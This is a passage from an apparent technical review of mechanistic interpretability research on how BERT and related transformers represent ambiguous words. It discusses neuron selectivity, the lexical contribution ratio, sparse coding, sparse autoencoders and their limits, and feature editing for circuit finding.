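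The usual explanation for such mixed responses is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Gurnee and colleagues added up the responses of three neurons from the same layer that each responded to "social security". Each also responded to other phrases, but these differed between neurons, so the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in their sample. The combination of "wooden" and "bat" might likewise be represented only by a group of neurons, so that a search for a single "wooden bat" neuron would fail.

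A neuron's response can also depend on the language of the whole passage. In one Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that responds to the programming keyword "return" only in code written in Go. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) found late-layer neurons that respond to common German letter or word sequences, but only when an earlier neuron that detects German text is active.

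Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested the contributions of attention and the feed-forward layer separately. Llama 2, a decoder, normally receives "poor" as one token, but it can be given "po" and "or" instead to check whether the vector at "or" comes to resemble the one for the intact word. They chose pairs of split words in which this resemblance was strong for the first word and weak for the second. They then copied one component's output from the first word's run into the second's and measured how far this moved the second's vector towards the first word.

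For pairs with the same ending, such as "po|or" and "err|or", copying the second layer's attention output covered 53% of the distance on average. For pairs with the same beginning, such as "fo|lder" and "fo|od", it covered only 1%, but copying that layer's feed-forward output covered 53%. Attention thus brings in the earlier piece, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the piece already there. Attention and the feed-forward layer had the same roles in all twelve models tested.

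This process is a plausible model of how "wooden" affects "bat", but those are two separate words, not pieces of one split word. When Busigin and Pinter copied the same attention output between word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", it covered 6.2% of the distance, compared with 50.8% for split words on a comparable measure. An article contributes much less to "cat" than "wooden" does to "bat", so the figure for a cue like "wooden" could lie anywhere between the two.

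They also argue that the feed-forward layer works gradually instead of switching on at a threshold. When they scaled its output from zero to its normal level, the similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. This doesn't rule out neurons with thresholds, because they scaled the output after the neurons had responded. To test for a threshold, one would have to scale the signal that attention delivers to the neurons.

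Models that give each position its own learned vector, as BERT does, needed five to ten layers to assemble a word, while models that use RoPE, which encodes relative position inside attention, needed one to five. BERT was not among the twelve models tested, but if it behaves like others with learned positions, it may combine a cue with a homonym over several layers.

### Direct evidence from BERT

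Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, measured how feed-forward layers change each context word's contribution to a token's vector. The nonlinearity makes this difficult. In the illustration above, "bat" and "wooden" each produce no response alone but together produce a response of 1, so neither has a separate share to measure. The researchers used integrated gradients, a method that raises all the inputs from zero together and credits each with the part of the response that its own increase produces.

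In BERT-Base, the feed-forward layers changed the contributions most in layers 3 and 9 to 11. The word pairs they amplified most included pieces of a single word and parts of multi-word expressions. Frequent co-occurrence did not explain which pairs were amplified, since its correlation with amplification was only 0.06 to 0.14. This is some evidence that BERT's feed-forward layers combine words into larger units of meaning. However, one of the researchers sorted the pairs by hand, and the study did not look at homonyms.

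The residual connection and normalisation then removed much of the feed-forward layer's effect. The residual connection adds back the vector that entered the layer, and in most layers this vector was more than twice as long as the layer's output. Normalisation then shrinks the dimensions in which that output is largest. A strong response from a neuron in BERT may therefore have little influence on the next layer, so an experiment should measure the neuron's effect after normalisation.

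Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, looked for single units that can distinguish the senses of a word. For each of 297 senses, they collected sentences that use a word in that sense and sentences that use the same word in a different sense, then checked whether any unit's response ranked the first group almost perfectly above the second. BERT-Base had such a unit for 17 of the 297 senses, and the smallest GPT-2 had one for 4. The search covered attention components as well as feed-forward neurons, about 83,000 units in total in BERT-Base. It also used each unit's highest response anywhere in the sentence, so some of the 17 units may respond to surrounding words that indicate the sense and not to the ambiguous word.

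### Comparing shared words with shared meanings

Most of the neurons that respond to "bat" probably do so in both of its senses. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, published in April 2026, Ait Hou and Hwa asked how much of the similarity between neuron responses comes from the word itself and how much from its meaning. They were concerned that researchers might see a neuron respond to both "bank" the lender and "bank" the riverside and conclude that it stores two unrelated concepts in superposition, when it only responds to the word.

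They took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, choosing two senses of each that are far apart in WordNet. They then compared the feed-forward neurons' responses at the target word in four kinds of sentence pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | $M_{\text{both}}$ | $M_{\text{word}}$ |
| **Different word** | $M_{\text{meaning}}$ | $M_{\text{neither}}$ |

Each $M$ is an average similarity. Pairs with different words and the same meaning use WordNet synonyms, which were available for 251 of the words. The lexical contribution ratio is

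$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{word}} - M_{\text{meaning}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}$$

The ratio is easier to interpret if a shared word adds a fixed amount $w$ to the similarity and a shared meaning adds a fixed amount $m$. The numerator is then $w - m$ and the denominator is $w + m$:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{w - m}{w + m}, \qquad \frac{w}{m} = \frac{1 + R_{\text{lex}}}{1 - R_{\text{lex}}}$$

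A ratio of 1 means that only the shared word matters, and 0 means that word and meaning matter equally. Ait Hou and Hwa tested the assumption that the two effects are additive and found deviations of less than 0.04. These are small on a similarity scale that goes up to 1, but less so compared with the difference between $M_{\text{word}}$ and $M_{\text{meaning}}$, which averaged about 0.12 in GPT-2.

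The ratio stayed above zero in every layer of all nine models tested, from BERT-Base to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The table shows six of the twelve layers in three small models. ELECTRA is an encoder of the same size as BERT-Base, trained to detect words that have been replaced.

| Layer | BERT-Base | ELECTRA-Base | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.662 | 0.686 | 0.735 |
| 4 | 0.471 | 0.428 | 0.494 |
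| 7 | 0.367 | 0.250 | 0.423 |
| 10 | 0.225 | 0.309 | 0.462 |
| 11 | 0.360 | 0.381 | 0.399 |
| 12 | 0.209 | 0.542 | 0.290 |

BERT's ratio falls from 0.662 in the first layer to 0.209 in the last, with a brief rise in the eleventh. By the formula above, a shared word contributes about 4.9 times as much as a shared meaning in the first layer and about 1.5 times as much in the last. Even in the last layer, then, BERT's neurons respond more similarly to two senses of one word than to two words with the same meaning.

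The ratio is 0.778 for the vectors that enter BERT's first layer, and it has already dropped by the time that layer's neurons respond. In GPT-2, it rises slightly over the same step, from 0.713 to 0.735. Ait Hou and Hwa attribute the difference to BERT's access to the context on both sides of a word. The drop in BERT, like Mossing's measurements, suggests that BERT starts to separate meanings in its first layer.

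Two problems make the exact values somewhat uncertain. WordNet synonyms are rarely perfect substitutes, which lowers $M_{\text{meaning}}$ and raises the ratio. The layer-by-layer figures use cosine similarity, which a few unusually large dimensions can dominate, as Scott and colleagues point out. Neither problem alone explains the main finding. Ait Hou and Hwa got the same ordering of the four conditions when they counted which neurons were active in both sentences. They also repeated the comparison on the 20 nouns of CoarseWSD-20, and a shared word still had a larger effect than a shared meaning in every layer of BERT.

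### The few neurons that distinguish senses

For each word and each neuron $j$, Ait Hou and Hwa also computed a sense selectivity index:

$$\text{SSI}_j = \frac{|\mu_A^j - \mu_B^j|}{\sigma^j_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $\mu_A^j$ and $\mu_B^j$ are the neuron's average responses in sentences with sense A and sense B, and $\sigma^j_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread within a sense. If a neuron averages 3 for the club and 1 for the animal with a spread of 0.8, its index is 2.5. They label neurons with an index above 2 as sense-selective, and those with an index below 0.5 as sense-blind if they respond strongly to the word.

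In BERT, 0.60% to 0.88% of each layer's neurons were sense-selective, or about 18 to 27 out of 3,072. This is a small set of candidates for a circuit, but some may have qualified by chance. The words had 5 to 15 sentences per sense. If responses were normally distributed and unrelated to sense, about 1.3% of neurons would still have an index above 2 for a word with five sentences per sense, though only about 0.03% would for a word with ten. Recomputing the index with shuffled sense labels would show how many of the candidates respond to sense rather than qualifying by chance.

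A neuron can also be truly sense-selective without combining the word with its cue. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found hundreds of neurons in GPT-2's first layer that respond to general properties of the surrounding text. A neuron that responds to sports contexts would have a high index for "bat", but it would also respond to "player" and "pitch". The interaction $I$ would distinguish it from a neuron that responds to "bat" in a sports context, but nobody appears to have computed $I$ for homonyms in BERT.

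Ait Hou and Hwa trained probes on different groups of GPT-2's neurons. Probes on sense-selective neurons identified the sense 91.1% of the time, compared with 68.9% for random neurons and 41.9% for sense-blind ones. Probes on every group identified the word itself about 85% of the time. Some of the contrast in sense accuracy is expected, because the researchers chose the sense-selective and sense-blind neurons for their high and low selectivity. The 41.9% is below chance, which is about 50% with two equally common senses. This is probably because they trained each probe on all sentences but one, which left the held-out sentence's sense slightly underrepresented and biased an uninformed probe towards the wrong answer.

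On CoarseWSD-20, the gap was much smaller. Sense-selective neurons, now defined as the top quarter by selectivity, reached 89.8%, all neurons together 88.3% and sense-blind neurons 83.6%. Some of these nouns have one very common sense, which makes high scores easier to reach. A probe with enough examples can also combine many weak differences into a reliable signal, so neurons that are nearly blind to sense individually may still help distinguish senses as a group.

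### Removing the neurons

To test whether the model uses the selective neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the neurons' responses at the target word with an average value. They did this in GPT-2 for 53 words, with 142 neurons in each group, and measured the change in perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text less well. Specificity is the absolute difference between the changes for the two senses.

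| Neurons removed | Specificity | Change for sense A | Change for sense B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | 0.66 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | 2.52 | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Random | 0.32 | −0.64 | −0.32 |
| Sense-blind | 0.24 | −0.07 | +0.17 |

Ait Hou and Hwa report that removing selective neurons is 6.6 times as specific as removing sense-blind ones. That figure averages the two selective groups, and most of it comes from sense B. For sense A, the specificity of 0.66 is only about twice the 0.32 for random neurons. Removing random neurons also lowered the perplexity of sense-A sentences, and by more than removing the sense-A neurons changed it. So the result for sense B is fairly convincing, but the one for sense A could be mostly noise.

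A second test supports the general conclusion. GPT-2 preferred words that fit the right sense, such as "loan" or "river" for "bank", 73% of the time. Removing the selective neurons lowered this rate by 8 percentage points, while removing the sense-blind ones lowered it by less than 1. In small models, removing selective neurons changed the output 3 to 5 times as much as removing matched groups did, but in models with 12 to 13 billion parameters it changed the output only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

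When Ait Hou and Hwa name the model behind an ablation result, it is always a decoder, never BERT. Neurons in a decoder miss any cue that comes after the word, so the experiment probably underestimates what such neurons could do in BERT. A version for BERT could remove the 20 or so selective neurons in each layer at the position of "bat" and measure how much less the cue shifts the prediction between "broken" and "asleep".

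### Word form in other units of analysis

Neurons may be the wrong units to study if each contributes to many features. Researchers train sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks, to rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, hoping that each feature will have one meaning. In GPT-2 and a Pythia model, 18% to 36% of the features active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both of its senses. An autoencoder with 128,000 features did no better overall than one with 32,000.

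Some of these features can't represent word form, although Ait Hou and Hwa interpret them all that way. Their main example responds equally to both senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. A feature active this often provides almost no information about which word is present. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun and Stolfo, 2025) found that features that are active very often tend to track properties such as a token's position or part of speech. A feature that tracks either of these could respond equally to both senses of "foot" without representing the word's form.

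Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for directions that represent word form across many neurons. For each of 62 words, they subtracted the average response to a synonym from the average response to the word, then found the main directions in which these differences varied. Removing 20 of these directions from the responses lowered $R_{\text{lex}}$ from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.29 in a Pythia model. With 50 removed, shared meaning had a larger effect than shared word form.

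It is less clear that this brings out a word's different senses. According to their table, removing 20 directions from GPT-2 raised the similarity between senses of a word by 0.019 and lowered the similarity between synonyms by 0.054. Those changes would widen the gap between $M_{\text{word}}$ and $M_{\text{meaning}}$, yet the same table shows it narrowing by 0.072. The figures fit if the signs of the two similarity changes are reversed. In that case, the removal mostly makes synonyms more similar and hardly separates the senses of one word.

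### What sense-blind neurons may be for

The simplest explanation for BERT neurons that respond to a word regardless of its sense is that training favors them, since BERT sometimes has to predict a word it can already see, such as "bat", whichever sense is meant. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) found that a model trained to predict masked words gradually loses information about the input word and then recovers it in the top two layers. These neurons could help with that recovery.

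Other neurons may retrieve stored information about a word before the network selects a sense. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found in *Softmax Linear Units* that early feed-forward features often turn tokens into meanings, for instance by combining the pieces of a split word. An early neuron for "bat" might add information about both sport and animals, and later layers might then strengthen one and suppress the other. Ait Hou and Hwa agree that sense-blind neurons probably represent the word before disambiguation. Removing such a neuron would damage both senses equally, so its specificity would be low even if disambiguation depended on it.

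Neurons that respond to a word regardless of its sense could also help separate its senses by removing what those senses share. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied neurons in the OPT decoders that respond to a particular word, or a few variants of it, whatever the context. Over 80% of these neurons add a vector that points away from the word that triggered them.

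Suppose the first coordinate of a vector represents the word "bat" and the second its sense. The club is at $(10, 1)$ and the animal at $(10, -1)$, and their cosine similarity is 0.98. A neuron that responds to "bat" and subtracts 8 from the first coordinate leaves $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, with a similarity of 0.6. The similarity falls even though the neuron changes both vectors in the same way. After normalisation, the sense would also make up a larger part of the vector that the next layer receives. This kind of subtraction could account for part of the fall in $R_{\text{lex}}$ across BERT's layers. But BERT's neurons might work differently from OPT's, because OPT has to predict the next word and no longer needs the current one, whereas BERT may have to reproduce it.

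Replacing the responses of BERT's sense-blind neurons with a suitable average would help to decide between these roles. Such a neuron responds about equally in every sentence with "bat", so using its average over those sentences would change almost nothing. Using an average over sentences about many other words would instead remove the information that the word is "bat". If BERT then failed to reproduce "bat" but still predicted "broken" after "wooden" and "asleep" after "hungry", the neurons would matter for the word's identity but not for its sense.

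## Splitting a word's vector into features for single meanings

Less than 1% of the neurons in any layer of BERT clearly distinguish two senses of a word, and some of those may only respond to the topic of the sentence. A direction can combine all 768 numbers in the hidden vector, so it might represent a sense more cleanly than any single neuron. To find such directions, researchers write each vector as a sum of a few learned parts. They first did this with older word vectors, which don't change with context.

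### An ambiguous word as a sum of its senses

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied methods such as GloVe and word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. They argue that the vector of an ambiguous word is close to a weighted sum of vectors for its senses. If "bat" had only two senses, this would give

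$$v_{\text{bat}} \approx \alpha\, v_{\text{club}} + \beta\, v_{\text{animal}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{f_{\text{club}}}{f_{\text{club}} + f_{\text{animal}}}, \quad \beta = 1 - \alpha$$

Here $f$ is the number of times each sense occurs in the training text. The sense vectors are hypothetical. For example, $v_{\text{club}}$ is the vector that training would have produced if a new word had first replaced every "bat" that means a club.

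The argument assumes a simple model of how text arises. Each short stretch of text has a topic, represented by a vector $c$ drawn from a normal distribution. The topic produces the words of the stretch independently of one another, with probabilities

$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{e^{\,c \cdot v_w}}{Z_c}$$

$Z_c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and the proof assumes that it depends almost entirely on the length of $c$. Under these assumptions, averaging the vectors of the words around a word, over all its occurrences, and applying a linear transformation gives that word's vector. The transformation is the same for every word. If 70% of the occurrences of "bat" mean the club and the rest mean the animal, the average context of "bat" is 70% club context and 30% animal context. A linear transformation preserves that mixture, so the vector for "bat" is a weighted sum of the vectors for its two senses.

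Real sentences have grammar, so their words are not independent given a topic. Arora and colleagues therefore tested the formula in two ways. They first merged random pairs of words into single invented words, each with two known "senses", and trained vectors for them. With ten pairs, the cosine similarity between the trained vectors and the formula's predictions was about 0.9. It was still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary.

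For real ambiguous words, they built sense vectors from WordNet's definitions and example sentences. The cosine similarity between a word's vector and the best combination of its sense vectors was 0.72 to 0.76, so the combination accounts for only slightly more than half of the vector's squared length. Some of the shortfall probably comes from estimating each sense from a single paragraph of text.

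### What the sum implies for BERT

Nobody appears to have tested the formula on BERT's own lookup table. It may hold roughly, because BERT uses the same table to score words at its output, where a word's probability also depends exponentially on a product with its vector. But BERT's input vectors may also represent spelling, grammar and other properties that the formula leaves out.

If the formula holds, it specifies how the vector has to change to represent one sense only:

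$$v_{\text{club}} - v_{\text{bat}} \approx \beta\,(v_{\text{club}} - v_{\text{animal}}), \qquad v_{\text{animal}} - v_{\text{bat}} \approx -\alpha\,(v_{\text{club}} - v_{\text{animal}})$$

The two changes point in opposite directions along the same line, and the change toward the rarer sense is larger. If "bat" means the club in 70% of its uses, the vector must move 0.7 of the distance between the senses to reach the animal, but only 0.3 to reach the club. A cue for the default meaning may therefore have little effect on the vector even when the mechanism works perfectly.

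A network could make this change by strengthening one term or by removing the other. Suppose "bat" has a club part of 0.5 and an animal part of 0.5, and nothing else. An attention head copies information from "wooden" that adds 1 to the club part, giving 1.5 and 0.5. If normalisation then restores the vector's original length, the parts become about 0.67 and 0.22, so the animal part shrinks even though no component subtracted from it.

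A first-layer head can contribute in this way, but removing the animal part completely is harder. If the head subtracted 0.5 from the animal part of "bat", it would do the same to "chair" in "wooden chair", which has no animal part. The subtraction has to depend on both "bat" and the cue, so a feed-forward neuron is better suited to it.

### Recovering the senses from the sum

The formula does not reveal the sense vectors, because infinitely many pairs of vectors add up to the vector for "bat". Arora and colleagues narrowed the possibilities by making all words share a limited set of parts. They looked for 2,000 unit vectors $A_1, \dots, A_{2000}$ such that every word's vector is close to a combination of at most five of them:

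$$\min \sum_w \Big\lVert v_w - \sum_j \alpha_{w,j} A_j \Big\rVert^2$$

This method is called sparse coding. The part that represents clothing in "tie" must also represent it in "trousers" and "blouse", so it corresponds to a recognisable meaning.

Sparse coding split the vector for "tie" into five parts. One was for clothing, one for electrical wiring and two for sport, with one of the sport parts close to "season" and "teams" and the other to "scoreline" and "goalless". The fifth, close to "operatic" and "soprano", is a mistake. Arora and colleagues note that the last one or two parts are often wrong. The parts seem to correspond to topics more than to dictionary senses, since two of them are for sport.

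Another test mixed a word's true senses with senses of other words, each described by eight related words. For "bat", the true senses included "nocturnal mouse wing cave", "cricket play baseball" and "wink briefly shut eyes". The method picked four of the 20 candidates as true senses. On average, 65% of its picks were right, and it found 75% of the true senses. Non-native speakers of English did about as well.

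*Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) let the number of parts vary and required all coefficients to be zero or positive. The GloVe vector for "apple" separated into parts for technology, fruit, dessert and living things. The vector for "China" had a part for pottery because the training treated "China" and "china" as the same word, as the most common version of BERT also does. Subtracting the part for books from "kindle" gave a vector close to "ipad". These are selected examples, but they show that changing one part can shift a word's meaning predictably.

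### One set of features for all of BERT's layers

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied the same idea to the hidden vectors of BERT-Base, where a word's vector differs from sentence to sentence. They wrote each vector $x$ as $\Phi\alpha$ plus a small error. The columns of $\Phi$, called the dictionary, are the learned features, and $\alpha$ lists how strongly each one is active. With the dictionary fixed, they solved

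$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - \Phi \alpha \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \alpha_c$$

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the vector, and the second penalises active features, so that most features are exactly zero for any given word. The dictionary was then adjusted to reduce the remaining error, with less weight given to common words such as "the", and both steps were repeated many times.

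They learned a single dictionary for all layers. Residual connections carry each layer's vector into the next, so a feature that appears in layer 2 should still be recognisable in layer 6. This helps in finding a circuit, because one can follow the same direction through the network and see where it becomes active. With a separate dictionary for each layer, one would first have to match features across layers.

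Features that stand for single words were usually most active in the early layers. Yun and colleagues studied one of them, feature 30, in detail. At the input, the words that activated it most were uses of "left" in any sense. After layer 2, most of these words were the verb, as in "he left his family", and after layer 4 all of them were.

They checked this on the Brown Corpus, where annotators had marked every word's part of speech. A logistic regression using only the activity of feature 30 after layer 4 identified the verb "left" with an F1 score of 96.5. (F1 combines precision, the share of the classifier's "verb" answers that are right, with recall, the share of actual verbs it finds.) A version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech scored 96.3, and an older tagger scored 94.1.

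One number separates the two uses impressively well, especially since the dictionary was learned without labels. But the comparison with the taggers favors feature 30. The regression had to handle only "left", while the taggers were built to label every word, and the researchers had picked the feature because it seemed to respond to the verb.

The labels also record part of speech instead of meaning. "Left" is a true homonym because its two meanings, departed and the left-hand side, are unrelated. But they also differ in part of speech, so a feature for verbs spelled "left" would pass this test equally well. Yun and colleagues describe feature 30 as "leaving, exiting", but the examples that activate it most after layer 4 also include the verb in other senses, as in a story "left unfinished" and a government that "left thousands unemployed".

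Other features look even less like single senses. Yun and colleagues describe feature 33 as the noun "light", meaning what makes things visible, but its top examples after layer 4 include a light-brown Volkswagen and a light-industrial building. Feature 16 is supposed to be "Park" as a name, but one of its top examples is about theme park guests. Both features seem to respond largely to the word itself, as most of the neurons do.

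The evidence about "left" is also only correlational, because nobody removed feature 30 to see whether BERT's predictions changed. Yun and colleagues used one method that could help identify cues, though they applied it to features that depend on long stretches of text. They replaced random words in a sentence with an "unknown" token, recomputed a feature's activity each time, and fitted a linear regression to estimate how much each word contributed. In a sentence with "bat", this method would show which words raise the activity of a feature for the club meaning. But a linear regression could misrepresent a case like "fruit bat", where the effect depends on the two words together.

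### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding has to solve an optimisation problem for every new vector. A sparse autoencoder learns to compute the answer in one step. Minegishi and colleagues use the standard form:

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step, the encoder, turns the hidden vector $x$ into a much longer list of activities $f(x)$. The second, the decoder, rebuilds the vector from them. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features. With ReLU as the function $\sigma$, which sets negative values to zero, training minimises

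$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The penalty on activity can favour features that combine several properties. Suppose the vector for "bat" in a baseball sentence is $(1, 1)$, where the first number stands for the word "bat" and the second for sports equipment. Two separate features, each with an activity of 1, incur a penalty of 2. A single feature for "bat as sports equipment", pointing along the diagonal, incurs a penalty of only about 1.41. An autoencoder with room for many features may therefore learn the combined feature, while a smaller one may use one sports equipment feature for "bat", "racket" and "glove".

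Both rebuild the vector perfectly, so the features found depend partly on the size of the autoencoder and on $\lambda$. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that accuracy fell smoothly as the penalty on activity rose, with no sudden bend to mark one setting as correct. The paper treats this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split the vectors.

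### Testing autoencoders on ambiguous words

Minegishi and colleagues tested whether these features separate word senses in GPT-2 small. In half of their 1,112 WiC pairs, the target word has the same meaning in both sentences. For each sentence, they recorded which feature was most active at the target word. Ideally, the same feature would be most active in both sentences when the word's meaning is the same, and a different feature would be most active in each when the meaning differs.

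The separation was modest. With an autoencoder of 24,576 features trained on the vectors after layer 4, this test gave the right answer for 66% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger autoencoders raised this to at most about 67%. Publicly available autoencoders also reached 66% for GPT-2 small, but only 51% for a small Pythia model and 52% for Gemma 2, a newer model with 2 billion parameters.

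They also compared three choices of $\sigma$, and ReLU did best, with an F1 score of 0.76. JumpReLU, which sets everything below a learned threshold to zero, scored up to 0.67, and TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest activities, scored up to 0.66. The two newer functions, JumpReLU and TopK, reconstruct vectors more accurately for a given number of active features, so Minegishi and colleagues concluded that better reconstruction does not guarantee features that separate meanings.

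That conclusion is sound, but the ranking of the two newer functions is misleading. If the same feature came top in every pair, recall would be 1, precision 0.5 and F1 0.67. JumpReLU's figures were almost the same, with a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.500, so it hardly separated the senses. The best TopK version had a slightly lower F1, but its precision of 0.69 and recall of 0.62 mean it got about 67% of pairs right, compared with 50% for JumpReLU.

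Minegishi and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 separates a word's meanings by measuring specificity, the share of pairs of uses with different meanings in which different features were most active. Specificity rose from about layer 6 onwards. Within layer 4, it was clearly higher for the output of attention than for the feed-forward layer or the full hidden vector. They concluded that deeper layers and attention help to distinguish a word's meanings.

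Attention must help distinguish a word's meanings, because only attention can bring in context, but specificity is poor evidence that it does. Minegishi and colleagues calculated that an autoencoder that activated features at random would have a specificity of almost 1, because its top features would almost never match. The autoencoders also rebuilt the vectors less accurately in the deeper layers, which could make the top feature less consistent. The attention output had a lower F1 score than the other two, so its top feature seems to have changed often even when the meaning stayed the same. This would be expected if that feature reflects the surrounding words more than the word's meaning.

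The most active feature may also have nothing to do with meaning. Minegishi and colleagues identified the words that top features make more likely. For "space", these words fit the meaning in each sentence, with "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity" in a sentence about astronauts and "occupied" and "vacated" in one about a gap between teeth. But for "ball" in the sense of a dance, the feature promoted "oons", "istics" and "park", which turn "ball" into "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark".

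### Do the features belong to the model?

A feature that separates two senses perfectly may still be more a product of the autoencoder than of the language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values, then matched the features in each pair as closely as possible. For a small Pythia model, 42% of the features had a close counterpart in the other autoencoder, but for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a larger autoencoder, only 30% did. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others.

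These autoencoders used TopK activations. ReLU autoencoders were more stable across runs, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used autoencoders with fewer features had found that over 90% of the features were shared between runs. Arora and colleagues also found substantial overlap when they repeated their sparse coding of fixed word vectors. Many of the features that appeared in only one run were still easy to interpret, so failing to find a feature for a sense in one autoencoder doesn't show that the model lacks one.

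The usual measures of feature quality can also be high when there is little to discover. In automatic scoring, a language model reads passages in which a feature is active, writes a description of the feature, and then tries to recognise further examples from that description. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that features from Pythia models with random weights often scored about as well as those from trained models, particularly in the larger models.

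Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens. A feature that is active on every "bat" is easy to describe and recognise, so it would score well without distinguishing any senses. Heap and colleagues found that features became less tied to particular tokens in deeper layers of trained models but not of random ones, a difference the scores did not reflect. Running the same comparison on an untrained BERT would show whether a supposed sense feature depends on anything BERT has learned.

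Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version, they kept every feature close to its random starting direction throughout training. Partly random autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on automatic scoring (0.87 against 0.90), identifying concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

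They also built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the vectors. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the features the autoencoders found were among the most common. This suggests that an autoencoder could have a feature for "pitcher" meaning the baseball player but none for "pitcher" meaning the container, even if BERT represents both.

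Autoencoders may still be useful, but these results change what one can conclude from a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 138 studies and argues that much of the disagreement comes from confusing different claims. An autoencoder might recover the true parts of a vector, find features with clear meanings, identify what the model uses, or be useful for a task, but doing one of these doesn't imply that it does the others.

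Paulo and Belrose likewise recommend treating the features as one useful way of dividing up the vectors, not as a complete list of what the model uses. A feature for the club sense of "bat" can then be worth studying even if another training run divides the vectors differently. But its average score and its autoencoder's are weak evidence about the feature itself, so it needs its own tests on new sentences, including difficult ones. For example, it should stay inactive for "bat" in a sentence about a bat that flew over a baseball field, and for "chair" in "wooden chair".

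Lamsiyah and colleagues also advise comparing autoencoders with simpler methods. In one study they cite, researchers controlled the language of a model's answers by adding a direction found by subtracting average hidden vectors. This worked much better than the same procedure applied to autoencoder features (84.5 against 42.3), though the two methods used different layers. The senses of "bat" are known in advance, so subtracting the average vector for the animal from the average vector for the club gives a candidate direction without an autoencoder.

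Autoencoders are more useful when researchers don't know in advance what to look for, and *Position* (2025) also recommends them for this purpose. They might show that BERT divides the uses of "bat" differently from a dictionary, or that it uses the same sports feature for "bat", "pitcher" and "club". A direction calculated separately for each word would show this less directly.

### Autoencoders trained on BERT

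Few researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on models like BERT. In *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, Nadipalli (2025) trained them on layers 3, 6 and 12 of BERT-Base to study how fine-tuning changes its features. Before fine-tuning, the layer 3 features that Nadipalli examined responded mainly to prepositions, articles and other structural words. Nadipalli did not test word senses and interpreted only the three most variable features in each case. The autoencoders had 1,024 features, only a third more than the 768 numbers in each BERT vector. Arora and colleagues used twice as many features for vectors of 300 numbers.

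*TRAIL-UKB* (2026) takes a more thorough approach, training one autoencoder per layer on the vectors from every position in uncorrupted inputs, but its transformer processes disease histories instead of language. Autoencoders for BERT would also need uncorrupted inputs, so that the ambiguous word is visible. No one appears to have published such autoencoders for BERT, or for its 2024 redesign, ModernBERT, with tests of how the model handles homonyms.

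### From a feature to part of a circuit

To place a feature for the club sense in a circuit, one has to find which components write it and which read it.

Let $d$ be the feature's direction. A head with contribution $c_{ij}$ writes $d \cdot c_{ij}$ units of the feature, and a neuron with output vector $u_k$ writes its response times $d \cdot u_k$ units. A later neuron can read the feature if its input weights $w_k$ have a large dot product with $d$, and a later attention head can read it through its query, key or value matrix. These products only identify candidates, because normalisation rescales the vectors in between and a neuron with suitable weights may never respond in the relevant sentences.

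Editing the feature tests whether anything reads it. One could take "The wooden bat was ___", reduce the club feature at "bat" to zero, and raise the animal feature to the level it has after "hungry". An autoencoder never rebuilds a vector perfectly, so simply inserting the new reconstruction would also discard whatever the autoencoder had missed. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change to the original vector:

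$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}\,(f' - f)$$

Here $f$ holds the original activities and $f'$ the edited ones. If the prediction moves from "broken" towards "asleep", some later component responds to the edited features. A change of the same size in a random direction should have much less effect.

Feature 30 would be a good first case for finding a circuit in BERT. It is about equally active for both uses of "left" at the input and nearly separates them after layer 4, so the components that produce the difference must be among the 48 attention heads and 12,288 neurons of the first four layers.

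## Swapping activations to find where the context takes effect

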